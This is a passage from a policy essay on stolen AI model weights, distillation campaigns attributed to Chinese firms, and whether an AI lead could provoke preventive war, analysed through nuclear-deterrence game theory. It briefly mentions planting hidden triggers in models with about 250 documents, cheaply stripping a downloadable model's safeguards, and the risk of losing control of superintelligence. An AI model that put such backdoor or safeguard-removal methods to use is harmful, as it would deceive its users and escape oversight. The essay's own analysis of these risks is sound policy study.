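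Secret use of a stolen model matters more for the balance of power than commercial use. A copied chatbot might take customers from an American company, but a hidden copy could help China break into American power grids or design weapons without the United States knowing that it needed to respond. If American agencies relied on the same model, Chinese analysts could also use their copy to search for inputs that make the model fail.

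Secret use could also speed up AI research. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that models built to automate research or produce training data could help China reach lasting parity. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes its owner's researchers five times as productive. A trailing country that stole it might get a similar boost, whereas stealing a model that only answered customers' questions would barely change the country's research. The fivefold figure is hypothetical, and a thief with fewer chips for experiments would gain less.

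The thief also has to be able to trust the stolen model. Lohn notes that researchers have used as few as 250 documents to plant hidden triggers in models, and that the Chinese government already worries about what foreign developers might build into their systems. A cautious general would hesitate to let a stolen American model choose targets. Having it write research code is safer, because engineers can check and test the code first.

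Lohn says China's motives for stealing AI used to be limited and are still mixed. Chinese developers have mostly competed on how widely their models are used, by giving away models that are good enough and cheap to run. But Mythos gave China a new reason to steal, because China couldn't buy access to the model and could find out what it was capable of only by taking it.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

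Distillation, or training on another model's answers, gives a rival part of what theft would without a break-in. On September 8, 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made their most detailed public accusation so far in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

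The companies allegedly bought access through resellers called "transfer stations" and spread their requests over many accounts to avoid detection. Moonshot drew on 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, and the agencies say the company trained K3 partly on output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that MiniMax switched its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic had reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax.

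These numbers are strong evidence that large-scale distillation took place. They are much weaker evidence for the agencies' further claim that distillation is the core of the companies' work rather than a supplement. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions in a frontier model's main training run. Copied answers can improve post-training a lot, especially if they include the copied model's step-by-step reasoning, but the Chinese companies still have to build the base model.

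Some of the dates are also odd. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. They could only have helped train later versions, and Sonnet 4.5 didn't exist in mid-2025.

Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) is more convincing. Fedasiuk supports punishing the fraud but credits R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's own change in reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. On this view, ending distillation would slow China's progress but not stop it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had conceded in April that distilled models don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale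 espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The House committees sided with the security agencies in November, concluding after a seven-month investigation that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Most of their report concerns American companies that use Chinese models. DoorDash, for instance, had deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

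The committees' chairmen also wrote that Chinese models no longer stay safely six months behind in hacking. But their main example, Zhipu's model, matched Mythos Preview after five months, so the lag had barely shortened. The bigger change is that anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the chairmen say removing its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing power.

China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as common practice, said that American companies distil Chinese models too, and promised "resolute countermeasures" against any attempt to suppress Chinese companies on this pretext. Distillation is common practice, but that doesn't rebut the charge that the companies used proxies to get around access rules. The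 agencies published no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government probably knew.

In July the ministry had made a better argument, that Chinese and American models come out too close together for copying to explain China's progress, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). This is somewhat persuasive for K3, which Moonshot released on July 16. The Trump administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 as late as June 23, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Unless Moonshot had much earlier access, it could have used Fable 5's answers only near the end of K3's training.

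Distillation probably reduces the need to steal models that are already on sale. A Chinese company that wants a better coding assistant can get much of the benefit of theft from queries, cheaply and without spies. But it can't query unreleased models, which are the ones most worth using in secret.

Access to released models may not last, either. The agencies advise American companies to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers, and in November the US government and the companies moved to block distillation altogether. Theft becomes more attractive as these efforts succeed.

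Stolen weights would also be ideal for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The thief could ask the stolen model unlimited questions unobserved, read reasoning that the owner hides from customers, and record the probability the model gives to every possible next token. DeepSeek has already used its own large models to train smaller ones. Doing the same with a stolen model would produce a somewhat weaker version that needs far fewer chips to run.

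### Whether computing capacity keeps the gap open

Gekker and colleagues write in their survey of security priorities that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate is too high for the models alone, since the whole American lead is six to nine months. It could be right if the thief also took the research methods behind several future models.

China already has enough chips to use a stolen model for some purposes. Finding a flaw in a widely used operating system might take a few hundred agents and a few weeks, and one good flaw can open thousands of networks. America's lead in chips would do little to prevent this, except by helping defenders find and fix the flaw first.

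Chips matter much more when a country wants to use AI across its factories, offices and laboratories at once. Running the same model, Colossus 2 could still do about 14 times as much work as Horinger. The United States could also train the next model sooner, because training and the experiments before it take enormous computing power.

By a simple calculation, the gap might return to roughly its present size in about a year. Suppose a theft brings China level with America, AI does most AI research in both countries, and the speed of research rises with the square root of computing capacity. With about a seventh of America's capacity, China would progress at 38 percent of the American speed, and after a year it would be seven and a half months behind.

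The square root is a guess, and the real gap might reopen more slowly. Followers can read published research and distil each new model, which may be why China's average lag since 2023 has been about seven months despite its shortage of chips. To keep up by theft, China would have to steal each new American model soon after the developer finished it, and every attempt would give the developer another chance to notice.

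## Whether leaders would think an AI lead worth a war

China has trailed the United States in AI models for years without bombing its data centers. A rival can evidently tolerate an ordinary lead, so an attack becomes plausible only if leaders expect the lead to turn into something much worse.

Two leaders with the same weapons and the same intelligence reports could reach opposite decisions about attacking a rival's AI project if they disagree about how likely it is to end with the rival dominating their country. To use invented numbers, suppose one leader puts that chance at 10 percent and thinks an attack would halve it, removing five percentage points of risk. If the leader considers domination and nuclear war equally bad, attacking makes sense only if the chance of starting a nuclear war is below 5 percent. A leader who puts the chance of domination at 60 percent, and also expects an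 attack to halve it, could accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 30 percent.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by experts on AI and security, RAND researcher Karl Mueller lists the powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to bring. They are military and cyber attacks that nobody can defend against, defences that work even against a nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A nuclear-armed state has most to fear from the attacks and defences, because they could take away its ability to retaliate.

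### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The following month, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They assume what advocates of a race already believe, including that superintelligence would be decisive, and work out what follows.

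The advocates' argument depends on two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including a way around a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, China and Russia would have to treat an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centers and chip factories before it succeeded.

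Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might make a limited attack, such as a cyberattack or a conventional missile strike, hoping that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. They call such an attack "preemptive", though strategists would call it preventive.

They consider three conditions under which the United States could race without this danger. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but the project would need too much electricity and too many chips and people to stay secret. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but only a very close race would give it that confidence, and neither side would then have time to spare for safety.

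China could also try to steal the model weights instead of going to war. Katzke and Futerman write that rivals may keep pace with an American project if their spies can get into it, but that a project closed to spies may provoke military intervention. Extreme security would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

The weakest step in the argument is from a threat to an attack. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that full-scale nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as an American superintelligence, so their argument depends on a limited attack that stops the project. These requirements conflict, because an attack mild enough for Washington to tolerate would probably only delay the project, while one that crippled the American AI industry would be very hard to tell from the start of a general war.

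Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that states can avoid the race, because they model it as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

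That conclusion depends on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, making the situation a prisoner's dilemma. A study that RAND publicised in December 2025 found that the race to AGI could take that form.

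Katzke and Futerman rate winning so low because they think the winner might lose control of its system, or a small group might use it to seize power at home. Not every government will agree. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that believes there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If that government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead.

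### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI began to improve itself rapidly. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he also thought the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. On that view, the current American lead of six to nine months might be decisive.

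How much such a lead is worth depends on how fast AI is improving. If some useful measure of AI ability doubles every year, a country six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the country 64 times as capable. Military usefulness can't be reduced to a single number, but this is why people who expect AI to improve itself worry about leads that would otherwise look trivial.

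*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that any single advance in AI would be decisive. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one that had only today's models, but in a close race the rival's models would be much better than today's. The paper also cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose study of earlier general-purpose technologies led them to doubt that states can quickly turn AI advances into military dominance.

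Weapons also take time to build. An AI might design a drone swarm in an afternoon, but a country would still need factories to make it and soldiers trained to use it. Hacking is the main exception, since a model can produce an attack and carry it out without a factory. If a lead of months became dangerous, it would probably do so first in cyberspace.

### Fearon's defence of nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon, known for a 1995 theory of why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off, thinks people who fear a decisive AI advantage greatly underrate nuclear weapons. He defines AGI broadly enough to include superintelligence, and still doubts that it would let one nuclear power conquer another.

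He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and it has kept them even though the United States has thousands more.

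Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer opponent. So even if AGI made the United States vastly richer and gave it a far better conventional army, the country couldn't safely invade China or force it to give way on something vital.

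To escape this situation, a country with AGI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons, and hitting them all at about the same time. Suppose there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 percent per target, the chance that at least one survives is nearly one in five.

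The independence assumption may overstate the attacker's difficulty, because a single cyberattack on the command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do now, and can protect the remaining radio links with random codes printed on paper. The effect of a cyberattack would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombs or overthrow the government. Nobody could rehearse the operation, so even a superintelligent adviser couldn't give a president a trustworthy estimate of whether it would work.

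Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. The rival can add decoys, or use hypersonic missiles that change course at random. It could also have a small nuclear device smuggled in, as tons of drugs already are. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could move some of its own to Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them.

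Fearon concedes that an AI able to brainwash generals would defeat most of these precautions, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems. He objects to arguments that give AI whatever power the scenario requires, because if an analyst can always imagine a stronger AI, the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere, at once.

Fearon is less sure about smaller conflicts. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. An AI that cleared its owner's networks of intruders while shutting down the enemy's communications could also greatly help a conventional army, at least for a while. He wrote in September 2025 that he didn't know whether this was realistic. It looks more realistic after the AI break-ins of summer 2026, although military networks are much harder targets.

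Fearon's argument is convincing for countries that have time to adapt, but it is weaker while one side's AI is improving quickly and the other side still relies on its old submarines and command systems. According to a commentary from the research institute LawAI, states that have fallen behind in this way can be expected to take high-risk steps to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. Some of Fearon's own countermeasures carry this kind of risk. If China hid nuclear devices in American ports, it would be safe from conquest, but an accident or a discovery by customs officers could start the war the devices were meant to prevent.

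### Attacks that start from false beliefs

Mueller thinks stability depends mainly on what leaders believe, whatever AGI can really do. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, Chinese leaders might attack if they think American AI is about to make their missiles useless. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse.

Mueller doesn't think AI would easily lead to war. It would have to give leaders a new reason to use force, and deterrence, which usually works between great powers, would then have to fail. He adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal what they could and rely on China's ability to put the technology to use faster. A government with that plan would have little reason to attack the country it was stealing from.

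Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. That is difficult when most public statements about AGI come from private companies that need to attract investors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and has written of an "eternal 1991". Katzke and Futerman think these phrases give China and Russia clear reason to worry.

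False beliefs can also prevent attacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. A government also seems unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, and from the outside a data center looks much the same whether it is serving chatbots or training a superintelligence.

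The same article warns that states have accepted a risk of nuclear war before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. It argues that they would be most likely to do so again if a rival's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion, improving itself faster and faster. Scepticism may therefore be a poor long-term safeguard, because a frightening demonstration could end it within days. A government that had never taken the problem seriously would then have no plan.

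### Uncertainty and speed

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about when this danger would be greatest. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks it would be greatest during the long period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend. States can count a rival's missiles in satellite photographs, but not its progress in AI, which is hidden in code and data. States that can't tell a defensive project from an offensive one tend to assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

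Kreps therefore thinks faster development could be safer, as long as governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power. She also expects AGI to help by simulating for leaders how a rival would probably interpret a blockade or a troop movement. Two governments that ran similar simulations might at least agree on which actions were dangerous.

Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks speed is much of the problem. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction, and they set up hotlines only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information.

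Part of the disagreement comes from their different forecasts. In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's timetable.

However, speed hasn't removed the uncertainty that worries Kreps, since public estimates of the American lead still vary widely. Companies racing each other have commercial reasons to keep secrets, and better protection against spies will make them even more secretive. Brundage has the better case, because Kreps's argument for speed depends on openness that fast competition tends to destroy.

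Uncertainty can also keep leaders from attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would hardly ever be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but nobody has an equivalent measure for AI that a president could use to judge whether waiting another month would be too late.

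### Which state would be more likely to attack

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which fear of AGI could lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

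Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes from the later version in *Import AI 430*. Leaders would consider how the balance of power was likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival was coming anyway. The last variable includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without going to war.

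For the United States and China, some of these variables strengthen the case for an attack and others weaken it. America's large lead in computing power could make a shift in its favour look lasting, which would worry Beijing. The dispute over Taiwan makes conflict seem more likely to both sides. But both have nuclear weapons, so an attack could bring enormous harm to the attacker, which couldn't be sure of doing more than delaying its rival.

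Burdette and Demelash think the danger is highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders "might roll the iron dice" then, they write, if they thought they could avoid a general war. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that when people who brief politicians persuade them that AI is powerful, the politicians may prepare better but also become more likely to consider an attack.

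The finding about monopolies makes sense, even though the state that is behind seems to have more to fear. Before anyone has AGI, the trailing state would have to act against a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, may believe that its AI would protect it from retaliation, and can see a rival getting close to ending its advantage.

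Two American decisions about nuclear weapons are somewhat reassuring. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep it that way, and in the 1960s it decided against attacking China's nuclear program. But this is a small sample from one country, and in the 1940s the United States had few bombs and no certain way of winning quickly, whereas a country with an AI monopoly might be more confident that it could.

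If Burdette and Demelash are right, stealable weights threaten the kind of advantage a state would be most tempted to fight for. A country might take years to build AGI and then lose its monopoly in the few hours it takes to copy the weights.

### RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise

RAND has also used role-play to study how people might reason in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called "Two Moonshots", in which participants advised the American president in meetings led by a simulated national security adviser.

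Participants first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company asked for government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. Participants had to judge both technical claims, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

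Participants often recommended peaceful measures, such as more investment, looser energy rules, and ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. They disagreed more about China. Those who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried mainly about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

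Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted the government to respond more aggressively, and so quickly that it would have to bypass its normal procedures. Whether participants expected such an advantage also affected how seriously they took options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

This fits the theory that beliefs about AGI drive the risk of conflict, but it is weak evidence. The participants discussed one scenario, always from the American side, and their choices had no real consequences. People who already favoured a hard line on China may also have been quicker to believe that being first would be decisive, in which case the belief didn't cause the aggressiveness. Rich Girven of RAND says the exercises are meant for preparedness, not prediction.

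Katzke and Futerman cite a more violent game, a simulation of a race to transformative AI in which the states that were behind regularly went to war. The players could take for granted that such AI was possible and would transform the world, but real leaders would first have to be convinced of that.

### What officials appear to believe

There is little direct evidence of what American or Chinese leaders privately think an AI lead is worth. Researchers at OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that AI will reshape the balance of power, and it looks for the effects in military force and deterrence, national resources, and governments' ability to understand a changing world.

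That is a broad view of AI's importance, but it is much weaker than expecting a single breakthrough to decide everything. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in officials taking AI seriously, so its paper probably doesn't understate how seriously they take it.

In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told the US Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). His example was a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the enemy unable to respond with cyberattacks of its own. The senators heard this claim but may not have believed it.

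Their governments' behaviour is somewhat better evidence. The 2026 disputes over chips, distillation and hacking show that both think AI is worth a serious economic and intelligence contest. But nothing they have said or done in public suggests that either expects the other to gain the power to disarm it within months.

Chinese beliefs may change more suddenly than American ones. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could be slow to recognise the danger. But IAPS also expects China to follow American projects closely, because the projects' security probably won't be good enough to keep Chinese intelligence out. Beijing's beliefs about American AI will therefore depend partly on what its spies can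 steal.

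## How stealable weights change the choice between theft, sabotage and attack

If a state fears a rival's AI, it can steal the AI, sabotage it, bomb its data centers, or leave it alone. The ease of theft affects how appealing the other options are, and the effect differs between the leading state and the trailing one. Nuclear strategists in the 1950s studied a related question about how the vulnerability of one side's weapons changes the other side's reasons to attack.

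### Vulnerable weapons and mutual fear

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that a nuclear weapon deters an attack only if it can survive one and strike back. He was responding to the many people at the time who assumed that nuclear weapons prevented war automatically, because any attacker would suffer terrible retaliation.

Wohlstetter calculated that if the Air Force spread ten obsolete bombers over ten heavily sheltered sites, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack by ten thousand Soviet missiles. A journalist had written that even that many missiles wouldn't make it sensible to attack a country with ten such bombers and ten hydrogen bombs. An earlier RAND paper, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, described a vulnerable bomber force as "an urgent invitation".

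An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two hostile states each value peace at 0. A state that strikes first loses 10, because the rival retaliates with whatever it has left. A state that waits and suffers a surprise strike loses 40. If both strike at once, each loses 30. Both prefer peace to any kind of war, but neither can be sure what the other will do.

If a state puts the chance of a rival strike at *p*, it expects to lose 40*p* by waiting and 30*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 20*p*, by striking. These losses are equal when *p* is 0.5, so the state does better to strike first if *p* is above 0.5.

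Suppose the state moves some of its weapons onto submarines, so that it would lose only 32 in a surprise strike. Its expected loss from waiting is now 32*p*, and the threshold rises to 0.83. The state needs much stronger evidence of an attack before it has a reason to start a war, even though its ability to attack hasn't changed.

Daniel Ellsberg named this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). His formula gives lower figures, 0.25 and 0.31 in this example, because it leaves out the case in which both sides strike at once. He used the idea to criticise putting American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of them on the ground, so they would add little to American retaliation but a lot to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would therefore need less evidence of a coming American attack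 before they launched their own.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether fears like these could multiply until a small chance of war became a large one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

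Schelling's analysis was more reassuring than his story. It implied that if fear doesn't justify an attack between calm, well-informed opponents at the outset, it never will. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, making a surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a 20 percent chance of such an irrational or mistaken attack, both accept the risk and wait. If one side's chance passes 50 percent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side expects this and attacks too.

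Nervous people make each other more afraid, because each side can see the other becoming more nervous. Schelling found that fear can also escalate between calm governments that rely on imperfect warning systems. A government that becomes more worried about an attack will set its system to react to weaker evidence. That makes a false alarm more likely, which gives the rival a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

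A first-strike advantage doesn't make war inevitable. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified conditions under which a crisis stays completely stable despite such an advantage.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Stealable weights are vulnerable in a different way from Wohlstetter's bombers. A bomber on an open airfield is dangerous because an enemy can destroy it and escape retaliation. An enemy who steals weights gets a copy, but the owner still has the model. Bombing the place where the weights are stored also achieves little, because the owner probably has backups elsewhere.

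More importantly, weights aren't a retaliatory force. A nuclear power that lost every data center it owned could still destroy the attacker's cities. In the example above, the attacker gained by striking first because it cut its loss from 40 to 10. An attack on a rival's AI wouldn't protect the attacker that way unless the rival's nuclear forces depended on that AI.

A leader who suspects a theft also has time to investigate, unlike one who suspects incoming bombers. Bombers could reach their targets within hours, whereas a thief needs weeks or months to get a stolen model working and longer to build weapons with it.

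Data centers fit the comparison better than weights do, because an attack can destroy chips, which can't be restored from a backup. But that danger comes from data centers being easy to hit, and would exist even if the weights were perfectly secure. Stealable weights instead change what each side expects the balance of power to be in a year or two, so they matter mainly for preventive war.

### Promises that a rising state can't keep

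In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that because war is expensive, two states should always be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. He gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. They may have private information about their own strength or determination and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement that both prefer to war.

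This second reason, which Fearon calls a commitment problem, explains preventive war. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger.

To illustrate Fearon's model with invented numbers, suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year. Each values a year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's, so having the disputed thing forever is worth 10. The declining state would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today but only 20 percent from next year on. War would do it damage worth 1.

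If the declining state fights now, it can expect 7, minus 1 for the damage war does to it, or 6. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer this year is everything in dispute this year, worth 1. From next year the rising state will be able to demand 90 percent, so the declining state would get only 1.9 in total. It therefore fights, although both sides would prefer a permanent compromise. In this example it would wait only if the damage from war were at least 6. Nuclear war could easily do more damage than that, which is one reason shifts in power between nuclear states don't usually end in war.

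The declining state in this account fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than an attack by its rival. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that there was no point in making it. He doubts that such fears caused the war on their own, though they made German leaders more willing to risk it.

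Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive war and preemptive attacks. In both, a state that holds back now may face a much worse bargain afterwards.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. He thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive advantage. If it did, no other country could punish it for breaking its earlier promises. Other countries might be delighted to share the wealth superintelligence produced, but they would be relying on the owner's goodwill to receive it.

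This makes the commitment problem about as severe as it can be, if the decisive advantage is real. One reader who had looked into the question put the chance of such an advantage below 10 percent, because disarming a nuclear power is so hard. At 10 percent, a trailing state would expect to lose much less by waiting, and the risk of nuclear war from attacking would probably outweigh that loss.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models the problem as a game. The leading state signals that it will behave well, and the trailing state sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it doesn't attack, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The trailing state doesn't know what kind of leader it faces, and an aggressive leader would also want to look restrained. By Fearon's reasoning, the signal is convincing only if it requires a sacrifice that an aggressive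 leader would be unwilling to make.

Fearon describes another way out, which is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. European diplomats used to call this "compensation". A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, so they had less reason to attack. Schelling makes a similar point about two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

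Weight theft gives the trailing state a share of the new power without the leading state's agreement, so the trailing state has less to fear from the future and less to gain by attacking. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists theft among the reasons superintelligence might not let one country dominate the world. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that stealing weights is arguably itself a kind of attack on the rival's project, since it narrows the gap between the two states. For the trailing state, theft may achieve much of what a strike would.

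Theft also reduces the uncertainty that makes bargaining difficult. Delaney notes that a country with spies in its rival's leading project will have a decent idea of what the rival's AI can do, but adds that this knowledge could backfire if it is frightening.

The leading state has less reason to welcome this kind of compensation. It can't choose how much to give, because a thief who gets the file gets the whole model. Fearon found that when states bargain over strategic territory, war is possible only if the smallest piece they can hand over causes a sudden jump in military strength. States can usually hand over land or chips in small pieces, but not a finished model, so a single theft might give the rival more than the leader would ever have conceded in negotiations.

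The thief then has its own commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to demand more. An American government that discovered a theft might similarly worry that China would use its new strength to demand more.

### A model of theft and attack

The following example puts these opposing effects together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, so the exact thresholds mean nothing outside it.

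Suppose the trailing state expects to lose 50 if its rival keeps the lead. It can try to steal the leader's model, which adds 1 to its losses and succeeds with probability *q*. A successful theft prevents 70 percent of the original 50, or 35, and the rest remains because the trailing state still has fewer chips. If it tries, its expected loss is therefore 51 − 35*q*.

The trailing state can instead strike the leader's data centers. A strike averts half of the loss but adds 15 for retaliation and the risk of a wider war, so the expected loss is 25 + 15, or 40. The trailing state prefers the strike only if *q* is below about 0.31.

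The leading state loses whatever the thief gains, so its expected loss from theft is 35*q*. Striking the data centers where the thief would run the model would avert half of that loss, or 17.5*q*. The strike itself would lose the leader 10, on the assumption that the stronger side loses less by attacking. A strike is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is above about 0.57.

| Chance that theft succeeds | Trailing state's loss if it steals | Trailing state's loss if it strikes | Trailing state prefers | Loss averted if the leader strikes, at a cost of 10 | Leader strikes? |
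|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5 | 40 | Strike | 1.8 | No |
| 30% | 40.5 | 40 | Strike | 5.3 | No |
| 45% | 35.3 | 40 | Theft | 7.9 | No |
| 60% | 30.0 | 40 | Theft | 10.5 | Yes |
| 90% | 19.5 | 40 | Theft | 15.8 | Yes |

When weights are easier to steal, the trailing state has less reason to strike and the leading state has more. Neither has a reason to strike while *q* is between 0.31 and 0.57.

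This result for the trailing state matches the dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe, in which a project that keeps spies out may provoke a military attack. The result for the leader fits Karl Mueller's point, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a state that had developed AGI might attack to preserve its advantage.

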